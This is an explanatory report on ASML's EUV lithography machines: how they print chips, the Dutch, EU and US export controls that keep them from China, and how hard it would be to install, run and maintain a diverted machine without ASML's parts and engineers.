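# EUV lithography machines and the difficulty of diverting them to China

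## What an EUV machine does and why China cannot buy one

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest patterns on the most advanced computer chips. Only ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, makes them. Its customers include TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. ASML says it has never shipped an EUV machine to China. The one Dutch licence known to have covered a sale to a Chinese buyer lapsed unused in 2019. In June 2026, news broke that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had told ASML's executives that a machine might be running in China. ASML denies it. To weigh that claim, and the separate claims about parts, recruited engineers and stolen files, readers need to know what the machine does and which rules keep it out of China.

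### How the machine prints a chip

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. In a chip factory, or fab, one machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film called photoresist. A lithography machine then projects an image onto the film from a reticle, a plate that holds the pattern for one layer of the chip. The machine's optics shrink the image on the way. Developing the film leaves the pattern as a stencil, and other machines etch or deposit material through it. The fab repeats this for dozens of layers, and each must line up with the ones below.

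How fine the pattern can be depends mostly on the colour of the light. The usual formula is:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer, and k stands for everything else in the process. Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), the text of a Dutch export order in the government gazette, uses this formula to help decide which machines need a licence, with k at 0.25. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that matter here use light of 193 nanometres. The best of them, the "immersion" models, hold a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to about 1.35 and gives a smallest feature of roughly 36 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With a numerical aperture of 0.33 the same sum gives about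 10 nanometres, and with the 0.55 of the newest "High-NA" machines about 6. These are limits for a single exposure. (Trade names such as "5-nanometre chip" are labels for a generation of technology and do not measure any feature.)

Producing light of that wavelength is the hard part. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), an account on ASML's website, describes a light source in which a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, striking each one twice. This turns the tin into a plasma that gives off EUV light and that ASML puts at 40 times the temperature of the sun's surface. A collector mirror, which degrades in use, gathers the light and sends it into the machine. Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the light travels through a high vacuum and the machine uses mirrors where a DUV machine has lenses. The reticle, which carries the pattern, is also a mirror.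 Light reflects off it onto further mirrors, which shrink the image and project it onto the photoresist. ASML needed a 250-watt source to expose 125 wafers an hour, and reaching that power delayed the programme for years.

### Why there is one maker

ASML's monopoly is the result of decades of development, not a single secret. The Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s, and American national laboratories, a group of American chipmakers and two Japanese research programmes all worked on the technology afterwards. ASML started its own programme in 1997 and partnered with the American chipmakers' group in 1999. It shipped prototypes in 2006, the year its head of technology had once expected volume production. The first commercial product with EUV-made chips, a Samsung phone, came out in 2019. The Japanese lithography machine makers Nikon and Canon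 never brought an EUV machine to market.

By then ASML had built up a chain of suppliers that a newcomer would have to copy or replace. ZEISS in Germany makes the mirrors, and TRUMPF, also German, makes the lasers. The light source comes from Cymer of San Diego, which ASML bought in 2013, and the droplet generator also comes from the United States. Intel, Samsung and TSMC paid for part of the research in return for shares. Hofman reports that when ASML wanted to raise output from 40 machines a year to about 60 in 2022, the main difficulty was its suppliers' capacity. This is the company's own account and naturally emphasizes persistence and partnership, but it still shows that ASML relies on other firms for much of what makes an EUV machine work.

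ASML had made 340 EUV machines by mid-2026, according to *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, an analysis The Economist published that July. The machine a Chinese customer ordered in 2018 was priced at $150 million. Later models cost more, and the High-NA machines cost much more.

The chips behind the most capable AI models are made with EUV machines. The Economist notes that Nvidia's H200, an AI chip that the Trump administration has agreed to let China buy, requires some of the latest ones. A Chinese chipmaker without EUV can still print fine features with DUV by multi-patterning, which splits one layer over several exposures, but this costs more and produces more errors. Some American experts think China could still make millions of advanced chips this way. The lack of EUV therefore raises the cost of each working chip and means more machines are needed to make it,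 but it does not stop China from producing AI chips. How much it limits the total is disputed.

### How the controls came about

An EUV machine needs a licence to leave the European Union. The EU's common list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, covers any chip-printing scanner whose light has a wavelength below 193 nanometres. Lithography also falls under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement through which governments coordinate such controls. National authorities decide on the licences, so the Dutch government decides whether ASML can export its machines.

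In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell one EUV machine to a Chinese customer. ASML has never named the buyer, but Silicon UK's *US ‘Pressured’ Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale* reports that the Nikkei Asian Review identified it as SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and dated the order to April 2018. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, from January 2020, American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. Their rules let them require a US licence for many high-tech goods made abroad if American components made up more than 25% of the value. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and, according to one of Reuters' sources, found that it was below the threshold.

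American officials therefore had to rely on persuasion. They held at least four rounds of talks with Dutch officials, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale during a visit in June 2019. The licence expired on 30 June 2019 with the machine still in the Netherlands. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, US officials gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology, and the Dutch government did not renew the licence. Reuters relied on unnamed people for its account of the pressure, but took the licence dates from the Dutch foreign ministry's public database. On 17 January 2020, DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020) reported that the ambassador had confirmed the pressure.

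One EUV machine had a valid licence for export to China for a time, but it was never shipped. The common claim that EUV machines "have never been exportable to China", which appears in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026), is therefore slightly inaccurate.

Two years after the SMIC case, which concerned a Chinese company, the question was whether a foreign company could put an EUV machine in its own fab in China. SK Hynix of South Korea makes memory chips at Wuxi, near Shanghai. In 2021 the site produced about half of the company's DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, or 15% of the world's supply. SK Hynix planned to upgrade it with EUV machines. In November 2021 the Taipei Times (2021), carrying a Reuters story, reported that the plan was at risk because American officials did not want the equipment in China, and that SK Hynix's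 chief executive, Lee Seok-hee, had raised the matter in Washington that July. The story relied on unnamed sources and described no formal refusal, but later public statements were consistent with it. The South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war* reports that Lee told reporters the company would put EUV first into its Korean plant at Icheon. Clarke's *SK Hynix caught up in US-China geopolitics* reports that the US trade representative, Katherine Tai, spoke in Seoul of "legitimate concerns" behind the restriction.

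In a Taipei Times story, Dan Hutcheson, then head of the research firm VLSIresearch, said of sending an EUV machine to China, "Once it's there, you have no idea where it will go after that." He added that China could always seize the machine. On this view, even a licensed machine in China is at serious risk of diversion, meaning transfer to a user barred from having it, largely regardless of who owns the fab.

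On 7 October 2022, the United States moved from persuasion to rules of its own when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, imposed new licence requirements on advanced chips and the equipment used to make them. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cites China's military modernisation, including weapons design and AI for military decisions, and the use of AI in surveillance.

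A provision that took effect on 12 October 2022 matters more for the machines' dependence on engineers. It requires "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the development or production of certain advanced chips in China. The term covers American companies, as well as American citizens and permanent residents wherever they work. Earlier controls of this kind generally applied only if the person knew that the work served a forbidden end, such as a missile programme. BIS dropped that condition for the most advanced chips, arguing that the mixing of civilian and military industry in China made such knowledge hard to obtain. "Support" includes services and the supply of foreign-made goods that American export rules would not otherwise cover. An American engineer who repairs a Dutch machine in a Chinese fab can therefore break the rule without shipping anything.

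The Dutch government then introduced controls on DUV machines in an order published on 30 June 2023, which took effect on 1 September. The order covers immersion machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less and align one pattern with another to within 1.5 nanometres. The second requirement, called overlay, matters because multi-patterning only works if the successive exposures line up. ASML's NXT:2000i and later models meet both requirements. The government expected few applications, 24 at the start and about 20 a year after that, and explained in Staatscourant that it wanted to know the end user and the end use before a machine left the country.

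In its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), dated 1 January 2024, ASML disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for two of the better models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of Chinese customers. ASML also noted that American rules of October 2023 restricted some mid-range immersion machines at certain advanced fabs. On 7 September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of two such models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, so ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington. ASML called this a technical change in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). In the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), the trade ministry stressed that it would judge each application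 on its merits and that the measure was not an export ban. Some measuring and inspection equipment joined the list on 1 April 2025, as the Government of the Netherlands had announced that January in *Klever* (2025).

As of early December 2026, EUV machines need a licence under the EU's common list, and no Chinese customer is known to hold one. The best immersion DUV machines have been on the same list since 15 November 2025. The mid-range ones, with an overlay between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres, remain on the Dutch national list, as does equipment that would raise a controlled immersion machine's output by 1% or more. Both points come from Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025). The Dutch list was still among the national lists that the EU published in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national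 dual-use control lists* (2026).

The latest change came on 20 November 2026, when the EU added further items for EUV lithography and for EUV masks (also called reticles), according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide by a seller of customs software. The machines already needed a licence, so the additions presumably concern equipment around them. American limits on support by US persons still apply alongside the European rules. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the MATCH Act, a US bill that would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment in China much further, had not become law by late November.

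### Machines, parts, engineers and knowledge

"EUV reaching China" can refer to a whole machine, parts of one, people who know how to build or repair it, or the knowledge itself in drawings, software and files. Each can reach China without the others and leaves different traces. The law already separates them to some extent. The Dutch order of 2023 covers machines, specially designed parts, software and technology, and the American rule of 2022 adds the work of US persons.

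The diversion of a whole machine is the easiest kind to check. ASML says a machine weighs about 180 tonnes and is roughly the size of a school bus, and only a few hundred exist. The company told American officials that it knows where all 340 are, including 26 that have gone out of use, and that none is in China. If one has been diverted, either it is missing from its recorded place or the record is wrong. Inspectors could in principle visit the recorded locations, but ASML's assurance is weakened because the company keeps the record itself.

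That record does not show where parts have gone. Fabs replace parts throughout a machine's life, retired machines contain thousands of them, and ASML's suppliers make many of the most important ones. The Economist reported that many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that an entire machine had gone to China, but some thought that components could have, perhaps through suppliers or other third parties. In its denial, ASML also said that it had not sent China any parts "specially designed" for EUV machines. That does not cover parts that a supplier or second-hand dealer might have sent, or parts that EUV machines share with other equipment. To show that parts have been diverted, an investigator would want invoices, customs declarations, or a serial number on a part found in a Chinese laboratory.

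An engineer who resigns in Veldhoven and takes a job in Shenzhen exports no goods, so customs officers have nothing to seize. ASML told The Economist that it cannot control where former employees work, though their confidentiality agreements still bind them. Whether such a move breaks any rule depends on the person's nationality and residence, the work they do, and what they pass on. Evidence has to come from employment records and people willing to talk. It can show that a Chinese team has experienced staff without showing that anyone committed an offence.

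Knowledge can be stolen without anything going missing, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Proof of theft tends to come from computer logs and court cases. Gore-Langton mentions a 2018 American ruling that a competitor set up by former ASML staff had stolen company secrets. Such a ruling is stronger evidence of what someone took than an anonymous briefing, because a court has tested it, but it doesn't establish what they could build with those secrets.

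Finding ASML parts in a Chinese laboratory's EUV prototype would not prove that a complete machine had been diverted, because all 340 could still be where ASML says they are. If a complete machine were found in a Chinese warehouse, that would prove a serious breach of the controls, but the people there might still be unable to get it to print.

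## Installing and moving a machine at Intel's factories

Two installations at Intel's factories show how much work is needed before the owner of an EUV machine can print chips with it. In March 2022 a machine from Intel's development fab in Oregon arrived at Fab 34, the company's new fab in Leixlip, Ireland. Two years later engineers from ASML and Intel assembled the first commercial High-NA machine at Hillsboro, Oregon. Most of the numbers come from Intel and ASML, which were proud of the effort and had no reason to understate it.

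### The move from Oregon to Ireland

ASML builds its EUV machines in the Netherlands, so the one that went to Leixlip had already crossed the Atlantic once. Engineers Ireland, whose article reads as Intel's own account, reports that four Boeing 747 cargo planes brought the machine back in pieces of up to 15 tonnes, and that more than 35 trucks carried it the rest of the way. The machine has 100,000 parts, held together by about 40,000 bolts and connected by 3,000 cables and over a mile of hose.

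Intel spent 18 months on design and construction to get Fab 34 ready for the machine, far longer than the machine's journey took. Preparing for its arrival took 20,000 working hours, or about ten years of work for one person. The machine spans four levels of the fab, from the basement up through the "subfab" under the cleanroom to a crane in the ceiling. The part in the cleanroom is the part people often compare to a school bus. Intel made the ceiling 10 feet higher than usual to fit the cranes that lift the machine onto its pedestal. About 700 connections link the machine to electrical, mechanical, chemical and gas supplies.

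Some of those 18 months went to work that any new fab would need, and Intel was building one anyway. A company that already had a suitable building would need less time.

More than 100 ASML staff supported the assembly and set-up, alongside trade contractors and Intel's engineers and technicians. A small group of Intel engineers and managers, who had spent years in Oregon preparing to spread the technology to other sites, began moving to Ireland to teach the local team. Intel needed all these people even though it owned the fabs at both ends and had ASML's full cooperation.

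### The first High-NA machine

ASML began shipping the High-NA machine in December 2023. Reuters' *ASML ships first "High NA" lithography system to Intel* (2023) mentions a photograph of one segment leaving Veldhoven in a protective case. The whole machine filled more than 250 crates inside 43 freight containers, according to Intel. Several cargo planes carried them to Seattle, and 20 trucks took them on to Oregon. Data Center Dynamics' *Intel completes assembly of High NA EUV lithography tool at Oregon fab* dates the delivery to January 2024. By April, Intel had announced that assembly was complete and calibration had started.

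Monique Mols, an ASML spokesperson, gave the best-known figure for the labour on a press tour in early 2024. The Taipei Times reported her as saying that installing the first system took 250 crates, 250 engineers and six months. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever*, the 250 included engineers from both Intel and ASML, and the six months was a forecast because the work in Oregon was still under way. Assembly there took about three months, and Tom's Hardware expected calibration to add weeks or months.

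If 250 engineers all worked full time for six months, they would put in 1,500 person-months, or 125 person-years. That is an upper bound on the engineers' time, because they almost certainly didn't all work full time throughout. The people who lift heavy modules into place have little to do once the machine is standing, and the people who align its optics can't start until then. Travelling staff also rotate. ASML's job advertisement *System Install Coordinator* gives a guideline of six weeks abroad followed by four in Veldhoven. If all 250 kept to that pattern, only about 150 would be on site at once, and the total would fall to 900 person-months. It would fall further if specialists came only for their own part of the job.

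The 1,500 person-months cover only the installation engineers, not the contractors who prepared the building or the staff in Veldhoven who supported the team remotely.

Published weights and aircraft counts vary because they describe different machines. The 150-tonne figure is for the High-NA model in Oregon, the EXE:5000. One of Intel's captions gives 165 tons, the same weight in American short tons. The 180-ton figure is for a standard EUV machine, the NXE:3600D, according to the Wikipedia article *ASML Holding*, which also says the machine needs three 747s. Raaijmakers, in *Doing nothing is not an option*, also gives three 747s for ASML's standard EUV machines. The four planes carried the Leixlip machine, whose model Engineers Ireland does not name. The High-NA machine is larger but has the lower published weight, most likely because some totals include equipment on the lower floors, such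 as the laser, and others don't.

### From factory test to acceptance

Before a machine leaves the Netherlands, ASML tests it thoroughly and then partly dismantles it for shipping, an ASML manager, van Norden, told DHL. One of the tests measures how closely the machine's patterns line up with those from another machine. Slides from ASML (2023) list a limit of 1.1 nanometres for the NXE:3600D, along with results from both the factory and customers' sites. ASML presumably measures twice because dismantling a machine and flying it across the world can disturb it.

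ASML can ship a machine without completing its factory tests. Early in the pandemic, some customers worried that shipping would stop and asked for their EUV machines before the normal factory acceptance tests, IO+ reported. In its results for 2021, ASML described a "fast shipment" process that left out some factory testing to get machines to customers sooner. In both cases the final tests took place at the customer's fab after installation, and ASML could not book the revenue until then.

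The customer and its contractors prepare the building, whose dimensions, cranes and connections must suit the machine. The modules then have to be protected from shocks and extreme temperatures during transport. ASML has long sent them by air, but in June 2024 it tried sending a reticle stage, which holds and moves the reticle, by sea. APM Terminals, which handled the container in Rotterdam, called the cargo "critical and highly sensitive". ASML says in its 2025 annual report that it is sending more shipments by sea instead of air. This weakens one argument against a covert transfer, that it would be noticed because it would take three or four jumbo jets. A container ship can carry thousands of containers, so the 43 that the High-NA machine filled would be a small part of its cargo.

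ASML's own installation department leads the work at the fab. According to the job advertisement, its coordinators prepare by reviewing the problems that came up when ASML built and tested that machine, and by collecting the parts, tools and work instructions. During the installation they plan each day with the engineers and act as the direct link to Veldhoven. Afterwards they follow up on faults. Candidates must be legally allowed to see technology controlled by American export rules. An engineer who gave the same knowledge to a barred user could therefore break those rules even if the hardware had already arrived.

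Once the modules are in place and connected, pumps have to empty the machine of air before the light source can illuminate the mirrors. Alignment goes from coarse to fine. According to Intel, a High-NA machine at ASML's laboratory in Veldhoven printed its first record-setting lines after a coarse calibration of its optics, sensors and stages, before it had reached its full specification. Some of the optical expertise comes from ZEISS, whose engineers normally travel to customers' sites to service projection lenses, according to ASML's report for 2020.

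The customer makes the final decision to accept a new machine. Acceptance testing formally checks that the machine meets the contract's requirements for performance, accuracy and throughput in conditions like those of a working fab (van Gerven, 2025, *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner*). The EXE:5200B, the High-NA model for volume production, can print long before it meets its requirements of 175 wafers an hour with layers aligned to within 0.7 nanometres.

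### What the work needs from ASML

Chipmakers move machines often enough that ASML sells relocation as a service. ASML plans the project, rents out the tooling and materials, and sends qualified install engineers who follow its standard procedures. It can also refurbish the machine to its original performance as part of the project. Customers can get current documentation and ASML's own software tools from a secure website. The service covers ASML's machines in general, so ASML's description of it doesn't show that EUV customers have to use it. In response to the 2026 allegation, however, ASML said that customers cannot move EUV machines alone.

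ASML runs training centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan where customers' engineers learn to troubleshoot and maintain its products. An experienced chipmaker would start with trained people, manuals and perhaps copies of some software, but it would lack the rented tooling and the specialist staff who install EUV machines.

The pandemic was a rough test of what happens when those staff can't travel. In the spring of 2020, ASML (2020) told investors that travel restrictions were making installations and major upgrades difficult. It began using headsets and smartphones so that remote experts could see what engineers in the fab saw and talk them through the job. Electronics360's *Using augmented reality to install and support semiconductor equipment* (2020) describes the method as helping with installation as well as maintenance. A quarter later, ASML reported that its field teams could support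 customers more independently.

Local teams can evidently do a lot with remote help from an expert, but in the cases ASML described, the local engineers were its own. In *Augmented reality to the rescue during the coronavirus pandemic* (Wolff Zatezalo, 2020), Keith Braunmueller, a group leader at ASML, said that engineers gain a lot from experience "that can't be captured in a procedure". He thought remote guidance was most useful for sudden faults and less useful for complex, planned work. Installing an EUV machine is among the most complex planned jobs these engineers do.

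### Whether installation has become quicker

Installations since early 2024 suggest that ASML has become faster, although companies announce different milestones and the times are hard to compare.

Intel had assembled its second High-NA machine by October 2024. TechPowerUp's *Intel Completes Second ASML High-NA EUV Machine Installation* (2024) reports that ASML now assembles a machine for the first time at the customer's site, instead of assembling it at its own site, taking it apart and assembling it again. Mark Phillips, Intel's director of lithography, said that the second installation went faster than the first because the teams had gained experience, according to XYang2023's *ASML: High NA EUV Assembly Speeds Up*, a forum post of the same news. Most of the supporting infrastructure was also in place by then. The new method saves time, but it makes the people on site more important because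 they work on a machine that has not been assembled before.

The clearest timing comes from Japan, where the chipmaker Rapidus (2024) announced on 18 December 2024 the delivery of a standard EUV machine, an NXE:3800E, to its new fab on Hokkaido. The machine made its first successful exposure on 1 April 2025, about three and a half months later. Rapidus' chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, said this speed was unprecedented, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Unveils 2nm Progress* (2025). Because the machine was the first of its kind in Japan, the speed can't be due to local experience with it and is probably due to ASML's practice at installing them. A first exposure is still an early milestone, and Rapidus did not plan mass production until 2027.

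High-NA machines take longer to reach full performance. ASML shipped the first EXE:5200B in early April 2025. That July, *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (van Gerven, 2025) said it had almost certainly gone to Intel. If so, Intel took about eight months from shipment to complete acceptance testing, which it announced that December. But SK Hynix had finished assembling one by early September, and *SK Hynix installs high-NA EUV production tool* (van Gerven, 2025) called it the first to be assembled outside ASML's premises. Intel's machine may therefore have arrived after April, in which case the process took less than eight months.

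The Belgian research institute imec (2026) received an EXE:5200 in March 2026 and expected to have it fully qualified by the fourth quarter, six to nine months later. Fewer than a dozen of these machines exist worldwide, according to a Reuters report relayed by TrendForce (2026), so data is still limited. Reaching commercial production takes longer. According to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), Intel was using High-NA machines for some layers of a processor by July 2026. That was two and a half years after the first crates reached Oregon, though much of that time went into developing the manufacturing process.

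Assembly can take about three months, and a High-NA machine needs most of a year to reach its full specification. Both times are for installations where the building is ready and the supplier wants the job to succeed.

### What a covert move would have to reproduce

The Leixlip move is a useful model for a covert one because the machine went from one country to another and started from a customer's site instead of ASML's factory. Anyone who wanted to do the same in secret, and print chips at the other end, would need:

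- people at the original fab who could shut the machine down, disconnect it and take it apart in an order that someone else could reverse, plus an explanation for the empty space
- transport for hundreds of crates, some with pieces weighing many tonnes, with protection from shocks and heat and with customs papers that hid what was inside
- a building with enough height, cranes, several levels of supporting equipment and hundreds of connections in the right places for that model
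- ASML's installation tooling or good copies of it, along with the work instructions and software
- an installation team, which at Leixlip included more than 100 ASML staff
- specialists who could get the vacuum, light source, mirrors and stages working together, and spare parts for whatever broke on the way.

Some of these requirements are mainly a matter of money. China builds large fabs and has contractors who can install cranes, pipes and power supplies, and a freight company can move a crate carefully without understanding lithography. The tooling, instructions and people are harder to get, because ASML controls the tooling and instructions and employs most of the people with the right experience. A covert team could try to recruit former installers. It could also send questions and pictures to an expert abroad, as ASML's engineers did in 2020, but each message would leave a trace and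 add to the number of people who knew about the operation.

The figures from Leixlip and Oregon also describe commercial projects, in which every month of delay costs money. Neither 100 staff nor 1,500 person-months is a minimum for getting an EUV machine to print something. A government that cared more about having the machine than about the schedule could use a smaller team and take years to install it. With no contract to satisfy, it could skip acceptance tests and settle for a machine that printed slowly and often broke down.

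A diverted machine might not need to print at all. Engineers who wanted to study how ASML built a mirror mount or a wafer stage could learn from a machine in pieces, which would require only the first two items on the list. Intel's experience is good evidence that a diverted machine would be very hard to bring up to commercial production without people who had done it before, but it is much weaker evidence against a machine being diverted and kept in crates.

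## Keeping a machine running in a chip factory

An EUV machine begins to wear out as soon as it starts printing. Its light source blows up drops of molten tin in front of a collector mirror, and some of the tin ends up on the mirror. The fab then needs new parts and people who can fit them, and ASML normally supplies both. How long a machine would last without those parts and people depends mainly on the collector mirror and the light source's droplet generator, which supplies the tin.

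The most detailed public figures on these parts date from 2019 to 2021 and are for sources of about 250 watts. The source in the NXE:3800E, the current standard machine, delivers more than 500 watts. *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput in next-generation EUV lithography* (Hummler, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains that ASML reached this power by improving the droplet generator, the drive laser and the collector. The older figures for how long parts last are therefore only a rough guide to current machines.

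### How the light source wears

The droplet generator is a heated vessel of tin. Gas pressure pushes the molten metal through a filter and out of a nozzle, and vibrations break the jet into small drops that merge into bigger ones on their way to the laser. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019), a set of ASML slides, gives the drops a diameter of 27 micrometres and a speed of 80 metres per second. The laser hit 50,000 of them a second at the time. The latest commercial sources hit 60,000, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. At the 2019 rate, about 300 grams of tin pass through the source every day.

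A generator stops when its tin runs out or something blocks the flow. The nozzle in one of ASML's tests was 5.5 micrometres wide, so a speck of dirt too small to see could clog it or push the jet off course. Fabs also lost production time on older machines because they had to power them down to refill the tin. WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019) reports that the NXE:3400C, which ASML was about to ship, could be refilled while running.

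The lifetime of a generator rose from about 100 hours in 2014 to over 1,000 in July 2019, according to the same report of an ASML talk. In November 2019, Fomenkov gave an average of more than 700 hours in the field. The July figure may be for the newest version, and Fomenkov's average for all the generators then in use. The 700-hour figure is safer for planning how many spares to buy.

The first laser pulse spreads each drop of tin into a target about 400 micrometres wide, and the second heats the target into a plasma. In 2019 it took 21.5 kilowatts of laser power on the tin to get 250 watts of usable EUV light. Most of the rest becomes heat, and the exploding tin also throws out fast ions, vapour and tiny particles of metal. The collector mirror, which is 65 centimetres across, sits in the path of the heat and debris.

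The vessel around the plasma contains hydrogen, which protects the mirror. The hydrogen is at about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure, thin enough to let EUV light through. It slows down the ions, and its flow carries tin vapour away from the mirror. Hydrogen atoms also react with tin that has settled on the mirror to form tin hydride, a gas that the pumps remove. Other hardware inside the vessel catches particles. If the pumps or the hydrogen supply failed while the laser was firing, tin would build up on the mirror much faster.

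Even with this protection, the collector slowly gets dimmer. Fomenkov compares three generations of machine and gives a target for a fourth:

| Model | Source power | Reflectivity lost per billion pulses | Time to swap the collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3300B | 80 W | 0.6% | 120 hours |
| NXE:3350B | 125 W | 0.4% | 50 hours |
| NXE:3400B | 250 W | 0.15% | 28 hours |
| NXE:3400C | over 250 W | not given | under 8 hours (target) |

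The collector in the NXE:3300B would have lost a tenth of its reflectivity after about four days of continuous firing at 50,000 pulses a second, and changing it took five days. By 2021 the same loss took 200 billion pulses, according to Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, a forum summary of a talk by ASML's Matthew Graham. The rate of wear was a third of what it had been in 2019. Firing 200 billion pulses continuously takes about 46 days at 50,000 pulses a second, or 39 days at 60,000.

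Much of the time spent on a repair goes to reaching the part and getting the machine back to normal afterwards. For the NXE:3400C, ASML added one door to the vessel for swapping the collector and another for servicing, and eliminated a manual adjustment of the laser beam. These changes would also help an owner without ASML's support, because they remove some steps that used to need an expert.

The drive laser has no comparable published lifetime. It stands on the floor below the cleanroom, where a weak beam passes through four large amplifiers before mirrors and lenses carry it up to the vessel. The optics between the amplifiers have to stay aligned, and the system has to keep light reflected by the plasma out of the amplifiers. TRUMPF, which makes the laser, is developing a more efficient one that it says will be simpler to service, according to an abstract in EUV Litho's *2026 EUVL and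 Source Workshop Abstracts* (2026). The abstract gives current source power as up to 600 watts.

### Mirrors, stages and recalibration

The parts beyond the light source wear more slowly, but their faults are harder to find. The mirrors that shape and project the image have more than 100 layers of coating. Each mirror absorbs part of the light and warms up, which changes its shape very slightly. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) reports that the NXE:3800E has actuators that correct for this. The corrections depend on sensors and software, so a fault in either can blur the printed pattern even when the mirrors are perfect.

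Two stages, one for the wafer and one for the reticle, move at high speed while the light is on. The clamps that hold the wafer and the reticle have to stay flat and clean. Dirt on the reticle does the most damage, because the machine then prints the same defect on one wafer after another. In 2019, Fomenkov reported about one new particle on the front of the reticle for every 10,000 wafers. A busy machine would process that many wafers in about a week. Some chipmakers cover the reticle with a thin transparent film called a pellicle, but it absorbs some of the light.

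The fab also has to keep recalibrating the machine. ASML accepts an NXE:3800E only if its patterns line up with those on a reference wafer to within 0.9 nanometres, and small changes in temperature or in the position of a part can cause an error that large. In a modern fab, separate measuring machines check the printed wafers and send corrections back to the lithography machine. According to ASML's annual report for 2025, this loop can adjust the settings wafer by wafer. Anyone trying to print working chips on a diverted machine would also need the measuring equipment, some of which requires an export licence too.

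### How much of the time the machines work

The industry usually measures availability, the share of time in which a machine is ready to print. Farrar reported that availability had reached 70% when chipmakers had five of the early tin sources, mainly because the collector lasted longer. WikiChip Fuse reports that by mid-2019 the worst fifth of machines were at about 70% and the best fifth were close to 85%. Two years later the range was 75% to 95%. DUV machines had reached 95% by 2019.

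*ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that availability across the High-NA fleet averaged 84% in July 2026, with a target of 90% for the fourth quarter. At 84%, a machine is down for about 27 hours a week, and at 90% it would be down for about 17. The current downtime is this high even though the machines are in the fabs and laboratories of ASML's best customers, with ASML's engineers on hand.

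Availability figures can overstate a machine's performance. Those in Fomenkov's slides exclude time spent on upgrades and on repairs to bring older machines up to the current configuration. Availability also doesn't measure speed. ASML specifies at least 220 wafers an hour for the NXE:3800E with a clean collector, so a machine with a dirty collector can be fully available but run slower than that.

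### How long a machine could run without new parts

Suppose that a standard machine with a 250-watt source has just received a new droplet generator and a new collector, and that no more parts arrive. The sums below assume that:

- the droplet generator lasts 700 hours, the field average in 2019, and runs day and night
- the collector loses 10% of its reflectivity for every 200 billion pulses, the 2021 figure, and goes on losing it at the same rate
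- the laser fires 50,000 times a second without a break, which exaggerates the wear on the collector because a real machine pauses between exposures
- the machine exposes 1,370 wafers a day, or half a million a year, a total that Maas and colleagues say 51 machines beat in 2022
- the fab keeps supplying tin, hydrogen, electricity and wafers, and nothing else breaks.

The droplet generator would stop the machine first, after 29 days and about 40,000 wafers. By then the collector would have taken 126 billion pulses and lost about 6% of its reflectivity, which an owner with no spares would hardly notice. If the generator lasted 1,000 hours, the machine would run for 42 days and expose about 57,000 wafers.

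Those totals count a wafer each time it goes through the machine for an exposure. A chip with ten layers printed by EUV needs ten exposures, so 40,000 exposures would make 4,000 finished wafers.

The collector would last far longer than the fab's normal replacement schedule suggests. At the assumed rate, it would take about 230 days of continuous firing to lose half its reflectivity. The machine would then still print at more than half its usual speed, because part of the time spent on each wafer goes to handling and alignment, which don't depend on the light. But this estimate extrapolates the 2021 figure well beyond the 10% loss it describes, and a very dirty mirror might degrade faster or light the pattern unevenly.

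The least realistic assumption is that nothing else breaks, since the machine has thousands of other parts that can fail. The 700 hours is also an average, so many generators fail sooner, and the figures come from different years and models. A reasonable estimate is that one set of source parts lasts about a month, but a machine could easily stop earlier. This fits with a May 2024 Bloomberg report, carried by the Taipei Times (2024), in which people familiar with the matter said that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts but didn't say how quickly.

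Running the machine for a year would take 13 generators that last 700 hours each, or nine that last 1,000. An owner with a dozen spares could therefore overcome the first problem that would stop the machine. A dozen generators are also much easier to hide than a machine, so tracking the movement of spare parts is at least as important as tracking the machines.

### What customers do and what ASML does

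ASML has over 10,000 customer support engineers for more than 5,000 lithography machines, according to ASML's *Customer Support*. That is about two per machine. Staffing one post around the clock takes more than four full-time people, so on average one engineer is on duty for every two machines. The average covers all types of ASML machines in use, including many from the 1990s that need much less attention. EUV machines almost certainly need more than two engineers each, but ASML doesn't publish a separate figure.

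A single hidden machine would need more staff than each machine in a large fleet does. ASML's support staff have over 30 different roles, and a big fab can spread its specialists over dozens of machines. The owner of one machine would need a specialist each for the laser, the stages and the optics, even if each had only a few days of work a month.

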